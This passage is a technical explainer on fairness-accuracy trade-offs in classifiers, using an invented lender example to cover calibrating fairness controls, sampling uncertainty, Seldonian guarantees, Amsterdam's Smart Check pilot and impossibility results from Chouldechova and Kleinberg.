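Another recommended way to combine the two aims is Chebyshev scalarization. It rescales error and disparity to run from 0 to 1, then minimises the larger of (1 − w) × error and w × disparity, where w is a weight between 0 and 1. In the example, the accurate, middle and fair models have rescaled errors of 0, 0.7 and 1, and rescaled disparities of 1, 0.5 and 0. At w = 0.5, the accurate and fair models both have a value of 0.5, while the middle model has max(0.35, 0.25) = 0.35 and is selected. It is the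 best choice for any w between about 0.41 and 0.67. This method can reach every point on a frontier, although some of its solutions may match another model on one measure and be worse on the other.

With a tolerance of 0.15, a program that compared the models directly would also select the middle model, but one that enforces the tolerance by searching for a λ, as OmniFair does, would skip it too.

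A lender could also choose between models at random. If it used the accurate model for half its applicants and the fair model for the rest, chosen by lottery, it would have an expected error rate of 0.25 and a gap of 0.15, which is better than the middle model. The reductions approach can use such mixtures. They also explain why Sharma and colleagues could show that every classifier on the population's frontier is optimal for some λ. Mixing two classifiers can produce any trade-off on the straight line between them, so the frontier is convex when lotteries are allowed. Skipped points are a problem for developers who need a single deterministic model from a limited family.

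### Why regression is easier to control

Disparity is more predictable in regression, where a model predicts a quantity with no threshold. Suppose the lender uses its scores to set interest rates. Full repair moves every score by 0.1 to reach the common distribution, so a predictor that gives weight w to the original score and 1 − w to the repaired one leaves each group 0.1w from that distribution.

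The squared distance from the common distribution therefore falls from 0.01 to 0.01w². To keep a share α of the original squared distance, the lender sets w to √α, following Chzhen and Schreuder's rule. Accuracy falls because each score moves by 0.1 × (1 − w), which raises the mean squared error by 0.01 × (1 − w)². At α = 0.25, w is 0.5 and the increase is 0.0025.

The difference in scores between groups shrinks in exact proportion to the mixing, whatever the shape of the distributions, because each person's prediction moves in a straight line towards the value at the same rank in the common distribution. This proportionality does not carry over to decisions made with a threshold. If everyone in group 1 scored 0.6 and everyone in group 0 scored 0.4, mixing the scores halfway towards 0.5 would give 0.55 and 0.45. The difference in scores would halve, but a threshold of 0.5 would still approve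 all of group 1 and none of group 0.

In practice, a developer has to estimate the distributions from data. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, study a stricter requirement that students of equal ability have the same distribution of predicted grades whatever their gender. Their method divides ability into intervals and matches the predictions within each one. Students in a narrower interval are more alike, but there are fewer of them. With the best width, the upper bound on the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of records, so halving the bound takes about eight times as much data. They also give rules for setting the control to keep unfairness within a stated limit, allowing for estimation error.

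### Control curves in a large benchmark

Most controls remain useful despite the problems described so far. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023) benchmarks methods that act during training, using 13,110 training runs with different control settings. The methods included the prejudice remover, a penalty on a smooth version of the gap, and a penalty on the statistical dependence between predictions and group. In most cases, larger settings gave smaller demographic parity gaps and more similar score distributions.

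Adversarial debiasing was the exception, showing no consistent relationship between the setting and the trade-off. The strength of its penalty changes with how well the network that infers people's group is performing. The prediction network therefore does not minimise a fixed total, so the proof of monotonicity does not apply.

In the benchmark, the gap also varied between runs at the same setting. Without any fairness penalty, the gap between men and women on Adult averaged 16.7 percentage points over ten trials with different data splits and random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.7. On a German credit dataset with 1,000 records, the average was 7.4 points and the standard deviation 4.4. On the German data, a single run at each setting would therefore show little about how the gap responds to a control.

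During training, disparity fluctuated more than accuracy on tabular and image data, but accuracy fluctuated more on text. Reducing the learning rate in stages, and stopping only when it was very small, made the final disparity more stable. A developer who stops training at an arbitrary point may therefore mistake a temporary fluctuation for an effect of the control.

### Calibrating a control

A developer can deal with most of these problems by measuring what the control does and relabelling its scale. Group thresholds set by binary search need no relabelling, because the user already specifies the gap. The procedure for other controls is as follows.

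1. Fix everything else, including the type of model, the training data, the complexity penalty and the rule for stopping.
2. Choose settings that run from no intervention to a point where the gap has reversed. Wei and Niethammer warn that evenly spaced weights often produce models bunched together on the frontier, so they space theirs roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.
3. Train several models at each setting with different random seeds. Measure the signed gap and the accuracy on data that played no part in training.
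4. Plot the average gap against the setting, and show how much it varies between runs.
5. Mark the flat stretches, where the gap changes by less than the variation between runs, and the reversed stretches, where its absolute value grows as the setting gets stricter.
6. Add more settings wherever the gap jumps. If the jump remains however close the settings are, no setting will give the values in between.
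7. Relabel the remaining range with the measured gap, and train a model at each new mark to check it.

Suppose the lender buys a model whose control has no stated unit. The sweep gives these averages, and results vary by about 0.01 between runs.

| Setting | Signed gap | Accuracy | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 71.2% | No intervention |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | 71.2% | Flat |
| 0.03 | 0.21 | 71.1% | Usable |
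| 0.1 | 0.13 | 70.8% | Usable |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 70.2% | Usable |
| 1 | −0.02 | 69.5% | Just past zero |
| 3 | −0.15 | 67.6% | Reversed |

A gap of 0.10 is three eighths of the way from 0.13 to 0.05, so the lender tries a setting three eighths of the way from 0.1 to 0.3, which is 0.175. The same calculation gives the other marks.

| New label (gap) | Old setting |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.039 |
| 0.15 | 0.083 |
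| 0.10 | 0.175 |
| 0.05 | 0.300 |
| 0 | 0.800 |

The lender can now hide the old numbers and block settings above 0.8. The accuracy column is worth keeping next to the new labels, because a control can follow the gap closely and still be far from the frontier. At a gap of 0.05, the best possible accuracy for this population is 70.45%, and the purchased model makes about five more errors per 2,000 applicants than a model with that accuracy would.

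The new labels apply only to this model and to applicants like those in the sweep. If the lender retrains the model or starts to attract different applicants, it has to repeat the procedure.

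## Checking a setting on new data

A gap measured on a few hundred applicants is only an estimate. The next few hundred will give a different figure, even if the classifier and the population stay the same. Before relying on a setting, a user needs to know how much the gap usually varies between samples and whether future applicants will resemble past ones.

### How uncertain a measured gap is

Let p₁ and p₀ be the approval rates in the two groups, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of people measured. The standard error of the demographic parity gap, which is the typical size of its random error, is

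√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ).

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured gap. With 500 people per group and approval rates near one half, the standard error is 0.032 and the interval is about ±0.06. Halving its width requires four times as many people in each group.

| People per group | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±0.139 |
| 500 | ±0.062 |
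| 1,000 | ±0.044 |
| 4,800 | ±0.020 |
| 20,000 | ±0.010 |

Suppose the lender has a tolerance of 0.05 and measures a gap of 0.05 on 500 people per group. The true gap could be from about −0.01 to 0.11. If the true gap were 0.08, about one sample in six would still show 0.05 or less.

Showing that a classifier meets the tolerance is even harder. The lender needs 95% confidence that the gap is below 0.05 and 95% confidence that it is above −0.05, so the measured gap must be at least 1.645 standard errors inside each limit. With 500 people per group, that distance is 0.052, more than the tolerance itself, so even a measured gap of zero would fail. With 4,800 per group, the distance is 0.017, and a measured gap passes if it is between −0.033 and 0.033.

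The uncertainty depends largely on the size of the smaller group. If 2,000 applicants divide evenly, the interval is ±0.044, but with 1,800 in one group and 200 in the other it is ±0.073. Adding more people to the larger group could not reduce this below ±0.069. For a subgroup of 50 people, the interval is at least ±0.14, which is too wide to confirm that a gap is within a tolerance of 0.05. Equal opportunity needs even more data, because only people who would repay count. With 500 applicants per group, about 300 in one group and 200 in the other would repay, and the interval for the difference in true positive rates is about ±0.08.

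A threshold search stops when the measured gap reaches the tolerance. If the lender searches for a gap of 0.10 on 500 people per group, the true gap at the chosen thresholds will exceed 0.10 about half the time. Measuring again on the same records would give 0.10 again, so the developer needs test records not used to choose the setting.

### Building the uncertainty into the setting

In 2019, Philip Thomas and colleagues set out a framework for "Seldonian" algorithms, which allow for this error. The user states a limit and an acceptable probability of breaking it, such as a gap of at most 0.05 with a 5% chance of failure. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains, this replaces tuning abstract penalty weights. The algorithm returns a model only if the data provide enough evidence that the model meets the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

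A typical Seldonian algorithm chooses a candidate model on one part of the data and tests it on the rest. The test uses a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value, whatever the distribution. For two groups of n people each, Hoeffding's inequality gives the gap a 95% margin of

√( ln(2/0.05) / n ).

The candidate passes if the absolute value of its measured gap, plus this margin, is within the tolerance. The margin is 0.086 for 500 people per group and 0.028 for 4,800. With a tolerance of 0.05, a model can pass only if the test data include at least 1,476 people per group. The margins are wider than the intervals in the table because they hold for any approval rates and any sample size.

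*Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees* (2023) applies the framework to models that transform people's features before another model uses them. Its algorithm also returns "No Solution Found" when it has too little data. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that an algorithm that always returned this result would never break the limit. The paper therefore also requires that, if a useful fair model exists, the chance of returning one must approach 100% as the amount of data grows.

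The user also needs a plan for when the algorithm finds no solution. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier paper on the framework, suggests returning to the existing way of making decisions, which might not meet the limit itself. For the lender, this could mean rejecting a model with a probable gap of 0.06 and keeping a common threshold whose gap is 0.25.

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification*, add a margin to group thresholds. Their method is for functional data, where each person's record is a curve, such as a series of activity readings. Half the data train the classifier, and the other half set the thresholds, using the smallest shift that meets the tolerance δ. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − η, the true disparity is no more than

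δ + C × √( ln(1/η) / n ),

where n is the number of records used to set the thresholds and C is a constant whose value the theorem does not give. To keep the true disparity within δ, a second version of the method searches for thresholds with a stricter internal limit. In the experiments, this limit was δ − √(2 ln(1/0.05)/n), or zero if that was negative, and n was the size of the whole training sample.

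The table shows the formula's results for the sample sizes in their simulations. The last column applies the internal limit to the lender, using its accuracy curve.

| Training records | Margin | Internal limit for a tolerance of 0.10 | Internal limit for a tolerance of 0.05 | Lender's extra errors in 2,000 at a tolerance of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0 | 12 |
| 2,000 | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0 | 8 |
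| 5,000 | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.015 | 5 |

Hu and colleagues repeated their main simulation 500 times and measured disparity on 5,000 new records each time. Without the margin, the median disparity met the tolerance, but the 95th percentile was sometimes slightly above it. With the margin, the median was usually below the tolerance and at least 95% of runs met it. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 5,000 records, both versions came closer to the lowest achievable error rate, and the difference between their disparities shrank.

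Hu and colleagues also used activity readings from 3,252 people in an American health survey to predict whether each person was under 20 or over 50. They measured disparities between non-Hispanic white and non-Hispanic Black people. The default margin was slightly too small for equal opportunity, so the 95th percentile of the disparities exceeded the tolerance. They recommend choosing the margin from the data. The developer splits the data at random about 100 times and picks the smallest margin that keeps 95% of the measured disparities within the tolerance. This worked in the survey data except for a slight excess at one small tolerance.

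### Scores close to the threshold

A model can also meet a fairness tolerance in training in a way that does not carry over to new data. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024) found this in *Fair and Accurate Regression* when they limited the exact difference in positive decisions instead of a surrogate for it. Their models scored many people very close to the threshold, so a small change in a person's features could reverse the decision.

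This happens because a decision counts as changed as soon as the score crosses the threshold. Moving the score any further would worsen the model's fit without narrowing the gap. To close the lender's gap, training has to move 125 people in group 1 below the threshold and 125 in group 0 above it. If it moves them only just across, and similar new applicants are equally likely to fall on either side, half the correction disappears and a gap of zero in training becomes 0.125 in use.

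Looser surrogates, such as the covariance constraint of Zafar and colleagues, partly avoid this because they depend on how far each score is from the threshold. Deza and colleagues propose enforcing the limit at several evenly spaced thresholds around the real one, which encourages the model to leave more space around it. In their experiments on real data, this method performed better on new records than the surrogates did.

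Moving group thresholds on an ordinary model does not create such a cluster, because the scores stay the same. The lender has only 12 or 13 people per group in each 0.01-wide range of scores. For any other design, a developer can count the people just above and just below the threshold before trusting the measured gap.

### Judging a whole curve

Sampling error also affects comparisons between whole fairness-accuracy curves. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, plotted two curves for the same model on COMPAS, using different test records for each. Between 62% and 66% accuracy, one curve looked clearly worse than the other.

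They therefore calculate an interval for the smallest disparity that a given type of model can achieve at a given accuracy. They start with a YOTO network, which can make predictions for any penalty weight, and measure its accuracy and disparity on separate calibration records.

The upper end of the interval uses an accuracy L that the network exceeds with 97.5% confidence and a disparity U that it stays below with 97.5% confidence. Together, these give at least 95% confidence that a disparity of U or less is achievable at accuracy L. This holds even if the network is poorly trained, because a single model with that performance proves it is possible. Poor training only makes the bound less useful.

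Suppose the lender measures an accuracy of 70.8% and a gap of 0.10 on 1,000 calibration records, half from each group. Hoeffding's inequality gives margins of 4.3 percentage points for accuracy and 0.086 for the gap. The lender can conclude that some classifier with at least 66.5% accuracy has a gap of at most 0.19. This is true but not very informative, since thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4 give 70% accuracy with no gap. With 10,000 records, the bounds improve to 69.4% for accuracy and 0.13 for the gap.

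The lower end is harder to find because a better model might exist that nobody has trained. Taufiq and colleagues estimate how much better it could be by training a few extra models, each for a single penalty weight. If any of these outperforms the network, they lower the bound by the largest difference. Training two extra models changed the bound for only two of the 12 curves they studied. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the network's shortfall becomes negligible with enough training data. With limited data, the lower bound is still partly a guess, because the extra models could have the same weaknesses as the network.

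A model whose disparity is above the interval is probably less fair than it needs to be. Taufiq and colleagues applied this test to several methods on census, criminal justice, photograph and text data. The table gives the share of each method's results that were above the interval.

| Method | Results above the interval |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% |
| Reductions approach | 21% |
| Penalty on average scores | 14% |
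| Penalty on a smooth estimate of the gap | 3% |
| Separate networks trained with YOTO's loss | 2% |

Training the YOTO network took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of the 40 separate networks. The 95% confidence level applies to each point on the curve separately, so a user who checks 20 points can expect about one interval to be wrong.

These intervals describe what one type of model can achieve. Sharma and colleagues estimate the best curve any classifier could achieve. Their method uses only each person's group and a probability label (the person's chance of having the positive outcome), and it does not train a model.

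1. Split the records into two parts.
2. On the first part, estimate the groups' shares of the population and calculate the best thresholds for a given λ.
3. On the second part, compare each probability label with the threshold for that person's group. The shares above the thresholds give the gap.
4. Use the same labels to work out each person's chance of getting the wrong decision. The average is the estimated error rate.
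5. Choose another λ by halving the search interval, and repeat.

The lender's curve came about this way, except that the lender's population is fully known. The proofs assume that the labels are the true probabilities, that the records are independent, and that every group includes people with each outcome. They also assume that the probabilities within a group vary smoothly, without many people sharing exactly the same value.

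The sample sizes in the proofs are very conservative. The second part alone needs about 215,000 records to guarantee with 95% probability that the estimated error rate is within 0.02 of the true rate. For the lender's common threshold, 1,000 records in each part would usually be enough to get within about 0.024. The guarantees also assume that λ was fixed in advance, but the search chooses it from the data. Sharma and colleagues suggest a fixed list of values to avoid this problem.

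Noisy labels can make the estimated curve too optimistic. Suppose the lender's labels are accurate except for applicants whose true chance of repaying is between 0.4 and 0.6. Their labels are randomly 0.1 too high or too low. The errors average zero, but the estimated accuracy at the common threshold rises from 71.25% to 72.5%. This happens because an applicant whose true chance of repaying is 0.5 gets a label of 0.4 or 0.6, and either label makes the decision look easier than it is. A developer who trusted this estimate would look for 25 more correct decisions in 2,000, an improvement no classifier could deliver.

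Sharma and colleagues tested noisy labels by taking probabilities from a logistic regression on the Adult census data. Their estimated curve still showed lower error than those of all but one of the other methods. They took this as a sign that the estimate is robust, but an overly optimistic curve would also show lower error. They leave a theory of noisy labels to future work.

### When narrowing the gap costs almost nothing

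In some applications, accuracy barely falls as disparity narrows. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or places:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
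- San Jose, California, could not inspect all of its 4,500 multiple-unit properties for safety violations every year.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support students at risk of dropping out, and the study selected the 10,000 at highest risk in San Salvador.
- DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for schools, provided public data for a hypothetical programme to help 1,000 projects at risk of going unfunded.

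Rodolfa and colleagues compared true positive rates, here the share of people needing help whom the programme would reach. In Johnson County, the rate was 50% higher for white people than for others. The largest disparity, as much as 250%, was in El Salvador, between students who were old for their grade and other students. The researchers then set a separate threshold for each group to equalise the rates while keeping the number of places fixed. They chose the thresholds on one cohort and tested them on a later one. Disparities fell substantially, and precision changed by less than one percentage point in every case.

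Three features of these cases kept the loss small. With a fixed number of places, an adjustment only swaps people near the cutoff, and the result depends on how the scores of the people swapped in and out compare. The study also measured precision among the people selected instead of accuracy over the whole population. Its aim was equal true positive rates, which a perfect predictor can satisfy even when base rates differ.

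Limited places alone do not guarantee a small loss. Suppose the invented lender can make only 200 loans. If it chooses the applicants with the highest scores, all 200 loans go to group 1 and 92% are repaid. If it equalises true positive rates, 109 loans go to group 1 and 91 to group 0, and the repayment rate falls to 87%. The loss is larger here because the best applicants in group 0 have much lower scores than those in group 1. In the four programmes, the people who gained places must have been about as likely to need help as those who lost them.

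Precision measured on a single cohort is also uncertain. About half of the 500 people selected in Johnson County were later booked into jail again, so the 95% interval for precision is about ±4 percentage points. A one-point loss would be too small to detect in one cohort. Rodolfa and colleagues tested several cohorts over time, which makes a large hidden loss unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

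### When the population changes

All the intervals and guarantees above assume that new applicants come from the same population as the test records. If the population changes, the same setting can give a different gap, even if the lender measured many people at the start.

Suppose the lender has set thresholds of 0.56 for group 1 and 0.44 for group 0, which give a gap of 0.10. Then a large employer closes, and the chance of repaying falls by the same amount for everyone in group 1. The model's inputs reflect the loss of income, and it correctly lowers their scores.

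| Fall in group 1's scores | Approved (group 1, group 0) | Gap at the old setting | Gap at a common threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 550, 450 | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 0.05 | 487.5, 450 | 0.038 | 0.188 |
| 0.10 | 425, 450 | −0.025 | 0.125 |
| 0.20 | 300, 450 | −0.150 | 0 |

In the last row, the two groups have identical scores. A common threshold would treat them equally, but the old correction approves 50% more people in group 0 than in group 1. It also slightly lowers the lender's accuracy, from 71.25% to 70.8%.

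A lender that monitors only approval rates can miss a fall in repayment. Suppose the chance of repaying in group 1 falls by 0.10 for reasons not reflected in the model's inputs. The scores, approvals and gap stay the same, but the 550 approved applicants in group 1 now repay 374 loans instead of 429.

A new setting is easy to find if the control is a tolerance and the scores are still accurate. After a fall of 0.10, searching again for a gap of 0.10 gives thresholds of 0.51 and 0.49. It takes longer to notice that the lender needs a new setting, because with 100 applicants per group each month, the gap measured over one month has an interval of about ±0.14. Narrowing this to ±0.06 takes five months of data.

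### Amsterdam's Smart Check

A correction reversed when Amsterdam tried a model called Smart Check on real welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model's code and documents through a public records request and spent eight months testing it. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals.

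Smart Check estimated whether an application deserved further investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model used 15 features, none of which directly recorded gender, ethnic background or other protected characteristics. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, an employee then checked the model's label. A flag did not mean automatic rejection, but investigators could ask for bank statements, call applicants to meetings and visit their homes.

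The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the false positive share. This is the proportion of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged, whereas the false positive rate is the proportion wrongly flagged among only those who should not be flagged.

Before using the model, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch citizenship and 13.7% of those with it, a ratio of about 1.3. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

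The city then reweighted the training data, much as OmniFair does. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. It did the reverse for the other applications. After retraining, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. The city did not try to correct other disparities. The difference between men and women remained, and the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

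Lighthouse Reports says the pilot covered every incoming application from June to August 2023, although the register had announced it for April to July. Most of the disparities had reversed.

| Stage | Groups wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|
| Original model, before the pilot | People without Dutch citizenship, people with a non-Western nationality, men |
| Reweighted model, before the pilot | Men; almost no difference between Western and non-Western nationalities |
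| Reweighted model, in the pilot | People with Dutch nationality, women (22% more often than men) |

The model also failed to make investigations more efficient. The number of investigations rose, but their chance of finding a problem barely differed from that under the old manual process. The training data may partly explain this. More than half of the past cases in the data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was probably too low and that raising it would have reduced the number of flags.

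A low threshold does not easily explain why the disparities reversed, and Lighthouse Reports did not find a definite cause. The applicants in summer 2023 may have differed from those of 2021 and 2022, as in the lender's example. The reweighting may also have fitted chance patterns in the earlier data. Sampling error in the pilot is a third possibility, but the investigation's written account gives percentages without the number of applications, so readers cannot calculate how large it might be. The city's figures are also somewhat uncertain, because its staff could not fully reproduce their earlier results.

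According to the Pulitzer Center's account of the investigation, the city had followed emerging best practice and invested heavily in the project. In late November 2023, the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

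## What no setting can achieve when base rates differ

When groups have different base rates, some measures of fairness conflict with accuracy, and some conflict with each other. More data and closer monitoring can fix many of a control's other problems, but they cannot remove these conflicts.

### The minimum cost of equal approval rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

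Let b, r and e be a group's base rate, approval rate and error rate, with a subscript for the group. Within a group, the base rate and the approval rate can differ by at most the error rate. For example, if 600 of 1,000 people would repay and the lender approves 500, at least 100 decisions must be wrong. The difference in base rates splits into three parts:

b₁ − b₀ = (b₁ − r₁) + (r₁ − r₀) + (r₀ − b₀).

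The part for group 1 is at most e₁, the part for group 0 is at most e₀, and the middle part is the demographic parity gap. Therefore

e₁ + e₀ ≥ (b₁ − b₀) − gap.

When the gap in positive prediction rates between two groups is zero, their error rates sum to at least the difference in their base rates. A tolerance of δ allows a gap of up to δ, which lowers this bound by δ.

For the lender, the bound at parity is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. At thresholds of 0.6 and 0.4, its error rates are 0.3 in each group, which sum to 0.6, so the bound has no practical effect. Most of the lender's errors come from uncertainty about who will repay.

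The bound matters more as predictions improve. If the lender could predict every repayment perfectly, it would approve 600 people in group 1 and 400 in group 0 without any errors. To approve 500 in each, it would have to refuse 100 people it knows will repay and lend to 100 it knows will default. The error rate would be 0.1 in each group, which exactly meets the bound. Parity would add 200 errors in 2,000 decisions, compared with 25 for the real lender, because a perfect predictor has no applicants with near-even odds of repaying whose decisions it could change. Accuracy would fall to 90%, still far above the real lender's 70%.

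For this lender, each changed decision adds 1/2,000 to the error rate and removes 1/1,000 from the gap. A penalty weight below 0.5 would therefore change no decisions, and any weight above 0.5 would close the whole gap.

The bound implies that at least one group has an error rate of at least half the base-rate difference. If that group is small, its errors may barely affect overall accuracy. Suppose the lender with perfect foresight had 1,800 applicants in group 1 and 200 in group 0. It could reach parity by keeping its decisions for group 1 unchanged and lending to 40 people in group 0 who will default. Only 2% of all decisions would be wrong, but the error rate in group 0 would be 20%.

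Zhao and Gordon tested the effect on the Adult census data, using adversarial training similar to that in Fairlearn's AdversarialFairnessClassifier. The last column below is the bound, calculated from the measured gap and the 0.197 difference between men's and women's base rates.

| Adversarial weight | Overall error | Sum of group errors | Gap | Lower bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
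| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Errors rose as the gap narrowed, as the theory suggests, but they stayed well above the bound. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 0.065 to the sum of the errors, while the bound rose by only 0.004. Most of the added error was due to a failure of the method, and a better method might avoid it.

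Equal opportunity has no such minimum loss of accuracy. A perfect predictor has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in every group, so it satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds whatever the base rates are. The real lender loses some accuracy by equalising true positive rates, about 11 extra errors in 2,000, but only because its predictions are uncertain.

### One control and several gaps

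The lender's control changes every disparity measure at once. Each cell below gives the figure for group 1, then group 0.

| Penalty weight λ | Approved | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625, 0.375 | 0.78, 0.61 | 0.39, 0.22 | 0.75, 0.65 |
| 0.067 | 0.54, 0.46 | 0.71, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.29 | 0.78, 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.67, 0.75 | 0.25, 0.33 | 0.80, 0.60 |

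At λ = 0.067 the lender satisfies equalized odds, but approval rates still differ by 0.08. At λ = 0.1 approval rates are equal, but both error-rate gaps have reversed.

The precision gap equals 0.1 + λ, so it widens as λ rises. Raising the threshold for group 1 leaves safer borrowers in that group, while lowering it for group 0 admits riskier ones. To close the gap, the lender would have to set λ to −0.1, which gives thresholds of 0.4 for group 1 and 0.6 for group 0. Approved borrowers in both groups would then repay 70% of the time, but the lender would approve 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0, twice the gap in approval rates at λ = 0.

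In the middle row, both the true and false positive rates match across groups by coincidence in this example. Each score s in one group corresponds to a score of 1 − s in the other, and the thresholds mirror each other in the same way. The true positive rate in each group is therefore 1 minus the false positive rate in the other. When the true positive rates match, the false positive rates must match too.

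The pattern no longer holds if the population changes slightly. Suppose group 0's scores were spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.7 instead of from 0 to 0.8. The base rates would still be 0.6 and 0.4, and λ = 0.1 would still close the approval gap. But the false positive rates would match at λ = 0.057 and the true positive rates at λ = 0.093, so no setting of this control would satisfy equalized odds.

### Why precision and error rates conflict

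The best-known dispute over these measures concerns COMPAS, which gives American defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared false positive rates and reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be labelled high-risk as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, compared precision instead and replied that defendants labelled high-risk reoffended at the same rate whatever their race.

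Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that when base rates differ, equal precision leads to unequal error rates. Take a group of n people with base rate b, and let TPR and FPR be its true and false positive rates. The classifier gives the positive decision to n × b × TPR people who have the positive outcome and to n × (1 − b) × FPR people who do not. If precision is v, the ratio of the second number to the first is (1 − v)/v. Rearranging gives

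FPR = b/(1 − b) × (1 − v)/v × TPR.

For group 1 at the common threshold, this is 1.5 × (0.25/0.75) × 0.781 = 0.391, as in the table.

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be proportional to b/(1 − b), the odds of the positive outcome. The lender's odds are 1.5 in group 1 and 0.67 in group 0, so group 1's false positive rate would have to be 2.25 times as high. The two rates can be equal only if both are zero. For example, a lender that approved half of the people in each group who would repay, and nobody who would default, would have equal precision, true positive rates and false positive rates across the groups.

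Chouldechova used records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If precision and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate for black defendants would be 1.63 times the rate for white defendants. The actual true positive rate was higher for black defendants, which raises the ratio further. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low and preferred 7, but a large imbalance remained at 7.

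### The same conflict in scores

A score is calibrated within groups if, among people in each group with a score of s, a share s has the positive outcome. Two further balance conditions require the groups to have the same average score among people with the positive outcome, and the same average score among people with the negative outcome. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

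The proof resembles Chouldechova's calculation. Let y be the average score of people with the positive outcome and x the average score of everyone else. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so by + (1 − b)x = b, which rearranges to

x = b/(1 − b) × (1 − y).

If both groups have the same x and y but different base rates, the equation can hold for both only if y = 1 and x = 0.

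The lender's scores are calibrated, so they must break at least one balance condition, and they break both. People who would repay have an average score of 0.69 in group 1 and 0.53 in group 0. People who would default have an average score of 0.47 in group 1 and 0.31 in group 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. In the lender's case, even if each average could differ by 0.05 between groups, the average score of repayers in group 0 would have to rise from 0.53 to at least 0.85.

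At λ = 0.067, the lender's scores are calibrated and its decisions satisfy equalized odds, which is consistent with the impossibility results. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) explains that these two properties are compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions apply to average scores, and Chouldechova's result applies to precision, which still differs between groups by 0.17 at this setting.

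Calibration also constrains decisions less than it seems to. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that a set of decisions could have come from one cutoff applied to calibrated scores if and only if, in every group, precision is at least the cutoff and the share of refused people with the negative outcome is more than 1 minus the cutoff. The lender's decisions at λ = 0.067 pass this test for a cutoff of 0.5. The lender could replace its detailed scores with two per group, using 0.78 for approved and 0.38 for refused applicants in group 1, and 0.62 and 0.22 in group 0. These scores are calibrated, and a common cutoff of 0.5 reproduces the decisions. An auditor who checked only for calibration and a common cutoff would miss that the lender holds the groups to different standards.

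### Keeping calibration and one balance condition

A developer who insists on calibration can sometimes also satisfy one of the two balance conditions. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to do this by withholding information. For a random share of the group with the better predictions, the system replaces each person's score with the group's base rate. Scores stay calibrated but become less informative, and the developer can raise the share until the two groups' averages match on the chosen condition.

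Suppose better data raised the average score of repayers in group 0 from 0.53 to 0.64. Repayers in group 1 average 0.69. Replacing the scores of 55% of group 1 with that group's base rate of 0.6 would lower their average to 0.64, but it would also raise the average for defaulters in group 1 from 0.47 to 0.54. Defaulters in group 0 would still average 0.24, so closing the gap between repayers would widen the gap between defaulters from 0.23 to 0.30.

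Even this is impossible with the lender's present scores. If the lender gave everyone in group 1 a score of 0.6, repayers in that group would average 0.6, still above 0.53. Pleiss and colleagues found the same problem when they tried to equalise false positives in COMPAS. On income data the method worked but increased the other disparity, and on heart-disease data it changed little because the chosen measure was already almost equal.

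Pleiss and colleagues proved that, if the original scores are the best available, no other calibrated method can meet the chosen condition with fewer errors. They still found the method hard to accept, because it worsens predictions for randomly chosen members of one group without improving predictions for the other. They recommend finding better data or features for the group with the poorer predictions and, in many cases, choosing between calibration and equal error rates.

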